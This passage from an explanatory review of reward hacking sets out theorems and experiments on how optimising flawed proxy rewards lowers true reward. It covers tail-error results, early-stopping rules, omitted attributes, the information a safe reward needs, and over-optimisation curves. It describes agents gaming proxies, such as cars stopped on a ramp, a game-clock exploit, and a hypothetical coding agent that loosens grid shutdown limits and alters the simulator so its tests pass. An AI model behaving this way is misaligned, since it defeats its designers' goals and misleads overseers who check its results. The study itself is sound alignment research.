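The approach to the limit can also be irregular. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated numerically that, with a bounded true reward and a log-normal error, the expected true reward rises, falls and then rises again to a higher level. They could not prove this and doubt that the numbers are reliable. Any second rise would be temporary, because Kwa and colleagues' theorem, which covers log-normal errors, implies that the expected true reward eventually returns to the average.

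### When the error depends on the true reward

Independence is a strong assumption, and a learned reward could easily violate it, for instance by making its largest mistakes on bad behaviour. The simplest way to relax it is to let the true reward and the error be jointly normal with covariance c. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the expected true reward of options above a high threshold is then approximately the threshold times

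(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a and b are again the variances of the true reward and the error. They state this for a true reward with a larger variance than the error, in which case the factor is always positive and optimisation keeps helping. It can even exceed 1. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = −0.4, it is 1.33, so the true reward rises faster than the proxy.

If the error has the larger variance, the factor can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra point of proxy lowers true reward by a quarter of a point. But a + c is the covariance between proxy and true reward, so the factor is negative only if the two were negatively correlated from the start. For jointly normal variables, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with true reward therefore never leads to a later decline in true reward.

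Other kinds of dependence are more dangerous, even if the error is zero on average at every level of true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal. The proxy is exact for behaviours with a true reward below −1 or above 1, but has a normal error with variance 4 for those in between. At a proxy score of 2, the expected true reward is 0.87. At a score of 4 it is 0.29, because a mediocre behaviour with a large error is much more common than one truly worth 4. Under ever stronger selection, the expected true reward approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better behaviours within the noisy range need smaller errors to reach the threshold. The example still shows the danger of dependence, because the true reward would have grown without limit if the error had been normal and independent.

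When the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the true reward, behaviours with high scores can have a below-average expected true reward. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the true reward is never negative and averages 1, and the error tends to be larger when the true reward is smaller. If the error exceeds a large x with probability 1/x², behaviours that score above 30 have an expected true reward of about 1/900. With a thinner tail of 1/x³, it is about 1/27,000. The thinner tail lowers the true reward more, the reverse of the usual pattern, because a given large error then requires an even smaller true reward.

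El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the true reward has no lower limit. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but its tail is slightly thicker for worse outcomes. As the threshold rises, the thicker tail eventually outweighs the rarity of any given bad outcome, and the expected true reward goes to minus infinity. A designer who checked the mean and variance of the errors for both good and bad behaviour would find nothing wrong.

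It is unclear which of these cases describes the learned rewards in use. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models for language models and found them mostly consistent with thin tails. But Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising small reward models eventually reduced true performance. Thin-tailed, independent errors would not explain that decline. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors are not independent of answer quality, because the features that produce large errors may also make an answer bad. They acknowledge other explanations, including heavy tails that their search missed.

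Feedback between an agent and its environment is another source of dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the system has shown. The proxy underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the true objective, but the candidate with the best proxy score had a true score of only 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. They kept the simulation deliberately simple and do not offer it as strong evidence about real systems.

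### The path of a learning agent

In the selection argument, behaviours are draws from a distribution. A learning agent instead changes its policy gradually, within the limits of what its environment allows. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) shows how these limits can make the true reward rise and then fall, even without random error or a heavy tail.

Their account uses occupancy measures, which list a policy's discounted visit counts. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Since value is linear in the visit counts, each reward function has one direction in which value increases fastest. The angle between the directions for the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two rewards disagree. It is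 zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

Karwowski and colleagues model learning as steepest ascent, in which the agent always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It starts inside the polytope and travels in a straight line until it hits a face. If the angle between the rewards is less than 90°, the true reward rises along this line. The face then blocks the agent, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

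Suppose a robot chooses each day between cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the bedroom and doing nothing. Cleaning the kitchen is worth 3 and cleaning the bedroom is worth 2, but the proxy swaps the two values. The policies form a triangle, with one corner for each choice.

| Stage | Idle | Kitchen | Bedroom | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
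| Edge reached | 0 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 2.74 | 2.26 |
| Proxy maximised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

At first the robot replaces idle days with cleaning, mostly of the bedroom. The proxy and the true reward both rise, because cleaning either room increases both. Once the robot has no idle days left, it can raise the proxy only by replacing kitchen days with bedroom days. Each replacement adds 1 to the proxy and takes 1 from the true reward. The proxy's wrong ranking of the two rooms therefore lowers the true reward only when the robot has to choose between them.

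A larger environment has many faces, and the agent may change direction at each one. The proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, so the agent's direction moves further from the proxy's original direction. The true reward therefore becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues. A small angle between the proxy and true rewards makes a fall less likely, and if the angle is small enough, the true reward rises along the whole path.

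To find out how often the fall occurs, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, branching trees and environments with random transitions. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and used blends of the two as proxies. They computed policies under increasing optimisation pressure, for example by gradually reducing a bonus for acting randomly. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. The effect was milder for agents that gave little weight to future rewards. The percentage depends heavily on how the researchers sampled the rewards, and real designers do not make mistakes by blending in random rewards. Still, the result shows that the fall is common even when no one sets out to construct it.

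### Stopping early

If a designer can put an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the geometry also indicates when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step from one policy to another could lower the true reward, for some true reward within that angle, exactly when

(gain in proxy value) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) · ‖R‖

The distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists of visit counts, and ‖R‖ is the proxy gain per unit of distance in the steepest direction. The rule is to stop before the first step that satisfies the inequality.

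For the cleaning robot, ‖R‖ is 2.16 and the true angle is 38°, so the right-hand side is 1.34. The first stretch is safe because it gains 2.16 per unit of distance, which is above 1.34. Moving along the edge would gain only 0.71, so the robot stops when it reaches the edge and keeps a true value of 2.26. Without the rule, it would end with a true value of 2. The best policy, which always cleans the kitchen, is worth 3, but the rule cannot find that policy because it only chooses a stopping point on the path set by the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training objective for finding, among all policies, the one with the best worst-case value over true rewards within that angle of the proxy.

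In the experiments, early stopping prevented the fall in true reward in every case, but it also gave up possible gains. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall, even though most of the candidates would still increase with further optimisation. If the proxy in the robot example had been correct, stopping at the edge would have given up 0.26 unnecessarily. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random environments to about 44% in a grid world where the agent can slip off a cliff. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs account for most of the average. In some runs the rule lost all of the available gain, while in others it left the agent with more true reward than full optimisation would have. The losses were smaller when the angle was small.

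The guarantee also depends on the angle θ. If the designer sets θ too low, the agent can lose as much true reward as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. The rule is also hard to apply in large environments, because visit counts are hard to estimate there.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a broader conclusion from the tail theorems. It argues that a harmful regime is plausibly the default for strongly optimised general-purpose AI, that developers cannot locate its onset in advance, and that optimisation therefore needs a principled limit. The theorems do not establish that harm is the default, because they show which errors lead to harm but not how common those errors are. That is an empirical question, and in Karwowski and colleagues'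 small environments, true reward did not fall in about four in five cases. The claim that developers cannot locate the onset in advance has better support. The stopping rule does locate a safe point in advance, but only if the designer already knows roughly how far the proxy is from the true reward, which nobody has written down.

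## Omitted features and the information needed for a safe reward

Many proxies go wrong by leaving something out. The score in CoastRunners omitted finishing the race, and the kitchen-only proxy omitted two of the three rooms. Wang and colleagues call this loss of detail objective compression and count it among three forces behind reward hacking. An omission may be harmless if the agent has no reason to affect the omitted features. The danger is greater when those features use resources that the agent could spend on its score.

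### Attributes that share resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person values. The person's utility U increases with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C also increases with every attribute, so once the resources run out, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot then changes the world gradually until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it forever if it has no upper limit.

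Suppose a robot looks after a kitchen in condition s₁ and a garden in condition s₂. The constraint is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0, and the owner's utility is −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), so improving either place matters more to the owner when it is in worse condition. The proxy is s₁ alone. The robot starts with some resources unused.

| Kitchen (proxy) | Garden | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −3.72 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.00 |
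| 1 | −1 | −3.09 |
| 2 | −2 | −7.52 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.42 |

At first the robot uses the spare resources, and the owner gains. From the second row on, it can improve the kitchen only by taking resources from the garden. All further improvements to the kitchen are together worth less than 1 to the owner, while the damage from neglecting the garden grows exponentially. The robot stops when the garden reaches its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the state of the world settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and raise one included in the reward.

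If the garden cannot fall below −1, the owner ends with −3.09, which is better than the starting value of −3.72. The owner ends worse off only if the garden's minimum is below about −1.23.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which omitting an attribute can reduce utility without limit. For any level of utility, optimising any increasing proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes the person below that level, provided that the attribute's floor is low enough. This holds if and only if, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Compactness here means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while the state remains feasible with utility of at least u. In the example, every feasible state with a utility of at least −10 has both conditions between −2.3 and 2.3.

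They also give a condition that is easier to check. The sensitivity of an attribute is the utility gained per unit of resource used to raise it, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). The set is compact if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, raising an attribute by one unit always uses at least some fixed positive amount of resource, and each sensitivity approaches zero without ever increasing as its attribute rises. The kitchen and garden example meets these conditions, with sensitivities of e^(−s₁) and e^(−s₂).

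If the owner's utility were s₁ + s₂, the robot could take the kitchen to 100 and the garden to −100 without reducing that utility, because each unit taken from the garden would be worth as much in the kitchen. The theorem therefore depends on diminishing returns, or on each further gain in one feature taking more from another. Both conditions are common, but the harm depends heavily on how strong they are.

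Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the end result as "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", which is too strong for any single world, because once the floors are fixed, utility cannot fall below its value with every attribute at its floor. In their illustration, a content recommender affects ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Maximizing a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement gives a utility of 14.1, compared with a maximum of 20.

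Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, get a milder result from similar assumptions. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns on each. Evaluation adds weight to the qualities it measures, while the others get only the weight the agent has absorbed from the designer's goals. Wang and Huang prove that the agent underinvests in the unmeasured qualities. Suppose two qualities matter equally to the designer, each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent gives the unmeasured one half the weight of the other. The agent then splits its effort 80 to 20 instead of evenly, and the designer loses 5% of the achievable value. Even if the agent ignored the unmeasured quality completely, the designer would lose only 29%.

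Wang and Huang also claim that the problem grows without bound as agents get more tools, because the interactions between tools multiply faster than evaluators can test them, but their model does not support this. If we extend the example to many qualities, the loss falls from 5% when evaluation covers half of them to 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred, because nearly all the effort then follows the designer's own weights. They acknowledge that the distortion is also weaker when work on a measured quality improves an unmeasured one.

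### Freezing what the proxy omits, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up can, in theory, prevent the loss. One is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy values the mentioned attributes as the person would with the omitted ones held fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the example, the robot would use the spare resources on the kitchen and stop at (0, 0). This is difficult in practice because the robot has to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

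The other change lets the person replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This doesn't protect against a wasteful robot, which could ruin the garden for a negligible improvement in the kitchen before the first check, so the best worst-case strategy is to switch such a robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes resources from an omitted attribute only to use them on an included one. Under this assumption, if the proxy includes the attributes with the highest current sensitivities, a small enough increase in the proxy is guaranteed to raise utility.

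Suppose the robot has reached (2, −2). The kitchen's sensitivity is 0.14 and the garden's is 7.39, so the owner should tell the robot to work on the garden. Both sensitivities reach 1 at (0, 0), which is also the best feasible state. With more attributes, the guarantee can end before the robot reaches the best state. If a proxy can include at most J attributes, the guarantee ends once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, even if others are less sensitive. Combining both remedies does get the robot to the best state. At each check, the proxy includes only the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the robot holds all the others fixed.

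These proofs assume that the robot changes the world little between checks and does not interfere with the person's ability to replace the proxy. The person no longer has to write down the whole utility function, but still has to know which attributes currently matter most, including any that nobody has thought to mention.

### A small error about means and ends

A proxy can also fail badly even when it omits no features. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies an environment with three states, which we can picture as a greenhouse. A robot waits for plants to grow, with a reward of 0. It then prepares the harvest, for a reward of −1, and harvests, for a large reward, say 20. Then it has to wait again, for 100 steps on average. It can also stay in the preparation state indefinitely.

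The full cycle earns 19 points in 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. Suppose the proxy gives preparation +1 instead of −1 because preparation leads to harvests. Under the proxy, the cycle then earns 0.21 per step, but preparing forever earns 1 per step. A robot that maximizes the proxy therefore never harvests, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. An error of 2 points in one state is enough to cause this because the robot can stay in that state indefinitely but can reach the valuable state only rarely.

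Learning from human choices can produce this error. A person who compares two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps from the same state, the standard method of Christiano and colleagues, given unlimited data, learns how promising each state is, up to a constant, instead of its reward. In the three-state example, an agent trained on the result gets −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove severe harm only for this example, but they expect the problem in any environment where good states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in.

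### How many bits a safe reward needs

A traditional argument for why AI alignment is hard is that human value is complex and fragile. The essay *but exactly how complex and fragile*, whose author professes confusion about the question, summarizes the argument as the claim that a good future is difficult to describe and that most futures matching a slightly wrong description would have no value. Assessing this claim requires knowing how much detail a description needs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a minimum for that amount in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

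In their model, an agent's policy leads to an outcome, such as the entire future record of a software system. Each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1, which they call consequentialist because it does not depend on how the outcome came about. The designer fixes a proxy reward without knowing the details of the environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

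They compare this agent with two baselines:

- An uninformed policy contains no information about either the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. V₀ is the expected true reward of the best such policy.
- An uninformed reward also contains no information about either, but the agent optimises it with full knowledge of the environment. A highly capable robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. V̄ is the expected true reward from the best uninformed reward function, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward it produces.

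The safety threshold V† can be anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀, and any expected true reward below it counts as catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is far above them. In such cases, an agent must be competent to cause harm. For example, a coding agent that does nothing to an electricity grid leaves it running as before, but one rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests might loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

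The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected true reward reaches the threshold, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward r\* and the proxy r̂, which is the average number of bits the proxy provides about the true reward. A designer who describes the true reward in k bits conveys at most k bits of information about it. Bern(x) is a coin flip that lands heads with probability x. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain.

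### The contingency plan

A simple case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose also that the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups. Only one group is attainable, and the designer does not know which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest.

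For a threshold of 0.5, half of these top-ranked outcomes must be safe, averaged over all the groups. By chance, only one in a hundred would be. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes at least 2.33 bits per group, and because the groups are independent, the total is at least 2.33 million bits. The proxy must, in effect, specify what to do in every situation the agent might face.

The table gives the minimum number of bits for a threshold of 0.5. The columns differ in the baseline term V̄ + σ̄/2.

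| Attainability p | Baseline 0.1 | Baseline 0.01 | Baseline one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7.4 | 23 | 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 740 | 2,300 | 9,000 |
| 1 in a million | 740,000 | 2.3 million | 9 million |
| 1 in 10¹² | 740 billion | 2.3 trillion | 9 trillion |

Lowering the baseline by a factor of 10,000, from 0.01 to one in a million, makes the requirement about four times as large, but lowering attainability, p, by the same factor makes it 10,000 times as large. The conclusion that a safe reward is impractical to specify therefore depends mainly on p, which nobody has measured.

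At an attainability of one in a million, the minimum is under 300 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. That is a lot to collect from people, because the answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 for their Atari agents. At one in 10¹², the minimum is about 290 gigabytes.

Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a coding agent. They argue that specifying one outcome in full might take terabytes, and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the designer only has to single out some safe outcome, and if one in a hundred is safe, this takes about 6.6 bits however long the full record is. Terabytes would be necessary only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare. That could be true among all conceivable records, but most of those are gibberish,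 and a short rule could exclude them. The theorem doesn't allow for such rules because it assumes that rewards are independent.

### Testing the premises

The theorem assumes that the rewards for different states are independent, so a designer who penalizes a blackout at 9:00 has told the agent nothing about a blackout at 9:01. Real preferences have far more structure. If the designer and the agent already knew that the true reward was one of 1,024 candidate functions, 10 bits would identify it exactly, whatever the attainability. The kitchen and garden utility also ranks infinitely many states with one short formula. The theorem therefore shows that a reward with no exploitable structure would need millions of bits, but it doesn't show that human values would.

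Theorem 2 relaxes the premise by dividing the outcomes into known cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell, meaning the chance of ending up anywhere inside it. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. If that were strictly true in a deterministic environment, a cell would be as hard to attain as a single outcome.

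The result depends heavily on this assumption. For example, a cell might contain a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If they are all attainable in the same environments, the cell's attainability is one in a million and the bound is 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the bound drops to 3.7 bits. An agent that cannot produce one particular log file may well be able to produce some log file in which the lights stay on, so the true value for broad categories is probably well below the higher figure.

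**Values independent of what is attainable.** The theorem allows the designer's preferences to affect which policy leads to which outcome, so doing nothing can be safe even when most outcomes are not. But it assumes that the range of attainable outcomes does not depend on those preferences. This premise is doubtful too, because people have shaped much of the world to suit themselves, for instance by building power grids that shut down before they fail.

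**Complete knowledge and a fixed objective.** The theorem assumes that the agent has complete knowledge of its environment and finds the best of all possible policies, which no real system does. The proxy doesn't change after the agent starts learning. It scores only outcomes, so the theorem does not cover an agent trained to imitate human actions. The paper's abstract claims that the results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. The conclusion qualifies this claim, noting that developers often stop training early and deploy systems with fixed parameters, and that such systems do not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open when these systems are safe.

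### Limited capability

A proxy with too little information to be safe under full optimisation can still be useful under light optimisation. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. They start from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and let the agent move away from it only as far as a penalty allows. The agent chooses the distribution over policies that maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(chosen distribution ‖ starting mixture)

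A higher λ means stronger optimisation. Theorem 3 assumes that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that the policies in the starting mixture sometimes differ in true value. Under these assumptions, for any information budget above zero, some proxy within the budget lets the agent do better than V₀ at some positive λ.

Suppose a robot can follow one of two routines, one worth 1 and the other 0, but nobody knows which is which, so V₀ is 0.5. The proxy is one tenth of the true reward plus normally distributed noise with variance 1, which gives about 0.004 bits of information about the better routine. With λ at 0.1, the robot shifts slightly towards whichever routine scores higher on the proxy, and its expected true reward rises to about 0.5025. The proof works in the same way. When the proxy is a noisy but unbiased copy of the true reward, the gain from a little optimisation is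 proportional to the variance in true value among the starting policies.

This result is weaker than its name suggests, because it proves only that some helpful proxy exists, not that a given flawed proxy helps when the agent optimises it gently. In this example, a proxy equal to the negative of the true reward would do harm at every positive λ. The theorem also gives no method for finding a good λ, and the guaranteed gain may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues stress that limiting a system's capability reduces the good it can do as well as the harm.

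### Learning preferences during deployment

Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent keep learning what the designer wants while it works. It can learn from the designer's reactions to what it does, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and from any evidence of the designer's preferences in the environment.

The contingency plan shows why this could help so much. The designer needed millions of bits only because the proxy had to be ready before anyone knew which of the million groups would be attainable. Once the agent knows which group is attainable, it can ask about that group alone, and a few bits are enough to pick out a safe outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's owner similarly benefits from judging what matters most in the current state instead of in every possible one.

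Marklund and colleagues do not prove that continued learning prevents catastrophe. Continued learning reduces the information needed for a safe reward only if the designer judges an outcome before the agent brings it about, since a correction that arrives after a blackout cannot undo it. The designer must also be able to recognise a safe outcome from what the agent reports. The evaluators who watched the robot hand in front of the camera gave feedback during training and still approved the wrong behaviour.

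## What experiments and deployed systems show

To measure how far a proxy diverges from the true reward, an experimenter must be able to compute the true reward and keep it hidden from the agent. The simplest way is to write both reward functions by hand and train the agent only on the proxy.

### Capability thresholds

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

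| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as networks grow |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Abrupt fall |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No fall |
| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Abrupt fall |
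| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No fall |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Gradual fall |

One of the four proxies with wrong weights did harm, compared with four of the five that replaced part of the goal or measured it in too few places. Nine cases are too few to show that this difference holds generally.

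The speed proxy illustrates how an abrupt fall happens. Cars join a highway from a ramp, and the agent controls some of them. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp. Suppose 20 highway cars drive at 100 km/h if nobody merges and at 95 km/h if one car does. If that car merges, all 21 cars average 95 km/h. If it parks, the average is 95.2 km/h, slightly better under the proxy, but the parked car never reaches its destination. A monitor would have no intermediate policy to detect, because a car that merges hesitantly does badly under both rewards. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition, and conclude that extrapolating from smaller agents is not enough to catch reward hacking.

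Capabilities other than network size also mattered. In Riverraid, under the proxy that undervalued smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did, after an early period in which both rewards rose. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly level. More testing for infections gave the epidemic agent better information but tended to lower the true reward slightly.

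Whether some of these agents failed depends on which reward one accepts as the true one. In the insulin case, the true reward is based on the expected cost to a patient who cannot afford much, with an emergency visit at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit. The larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the total cost rose. A doctor might call that an improvement. The traffic cases are more convincing because hardly anyone would defend leaving a car on the ramp.

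In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated, even when hacking occurred. Only the speed proxy was negatively correlated with the true reward. The theory of selection and of learning paths predicts this pattern.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a monitor without access to the true reward could catch the bad policies. Their detectors measured how far an agent's choices differed from those of a smaller, trusted agent. In the best result, a detector had an 89% chance of ranking a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing. But every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so these percentages are rough.

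All of these are cases of reward misspecification, not tampering. The closest case to tampering involved some Riverraid agents that were rewarded for surviving without shooting. They found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

### The over-optimisation curves

Most language model tasks have no hand-written reward, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

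The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward, and training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell.

To put the two methods on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the initial one by KL divergence. For best-of-n this can be calculated exactly:

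KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The best of 1,000 answers is about 6 nats from the initial policy, and the best of 60,000 about 10.

They plotted reward against d, the square root of this divergence, because KL grows with the square of a small change in policy. For example, if a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, raising one of them to 60% gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, and raising it to 70% gives 0.082. Doubling the change roughly quadruples the KL divergence, so the square root is roughly proportional to the size of the change. In best-of-n sampling, if scores are normally distributed, the highest of n draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The KL divergence is close to log n, so the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d.

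The fitted curves for the gold score are

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly over-optimisation sets in. Both depend on the method, the size of the proxy model and the amount of data used to train it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). The next table uses made-up coefficients, with β = 0.2 for both methods, α = 1 for best-of-n and α = 0.6 for reinforcement learning.

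| KL (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | – | 1.39 |
| 400 | 20 | – | 0.02 |

In these made-up figures, best-of-n has lost all its gains at 25 nats, though reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers per question. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect, both while the true score rises and while it falls. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or true score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

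Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Their reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse or needed an extra parameter.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so over-optimisation set in later and did less damage. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger agents did worse. The comparison here covered only two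 sizes, and both models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so it would be unwise to conclude that a larger policy is no more dangerous.

Adding a KL penalty to the reward had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL, though Gao and colleagues suspected this result was sensitive to their training settings.

They also used their formula to estimate the effect of fresh feedback. In this estimate, developers use k reward models in turn, each trained on fresh comparisons and used for an equal share of the distance d. If α and β stay the same each time, the gold score at d is β·d·log k higher than with one reward model. With the coefficients in the table, using two reward models in turn would double the score at d = 10, from 1.39 to 2.78. The experiments did not test this, and the formula must fail once the intervals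 become very short.

The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people, as one example shows. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer a small proxy scored highest among 10 was the correct one, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, though its gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer was a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. The curves therefore measure the gap between two reward models and leave out any further gap between the gold model and what people want.

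### Later work on the curves

Over-optimisation also occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The paper used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones as a stand-in for true reward. Correcting for answer length, which is known to fool judges, did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

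The idea that a given KL is safe has held up less well. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained models of three sizes with a bonus for varied output instead of the usual penalty for leaving the base policy. At similar values of KL, the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models did not collapse straight away. Developers therefore cannot assume that a KL limit found on one model will work for another.

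Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given question, and the developer has M comparisons. No policy within K nats of the base policy can then improve on it by more than

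σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

on average. The first limit comes from the optimisation, since a budget of K nats buys roughly a choice among e^K answers. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the comparisons reveal nothing about any of the others.

With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the data limit is 4.17σ, and raising the KL budget above 8.7 nats does not increase it. Using ten times as many comparisons increases the limit by only 12%.

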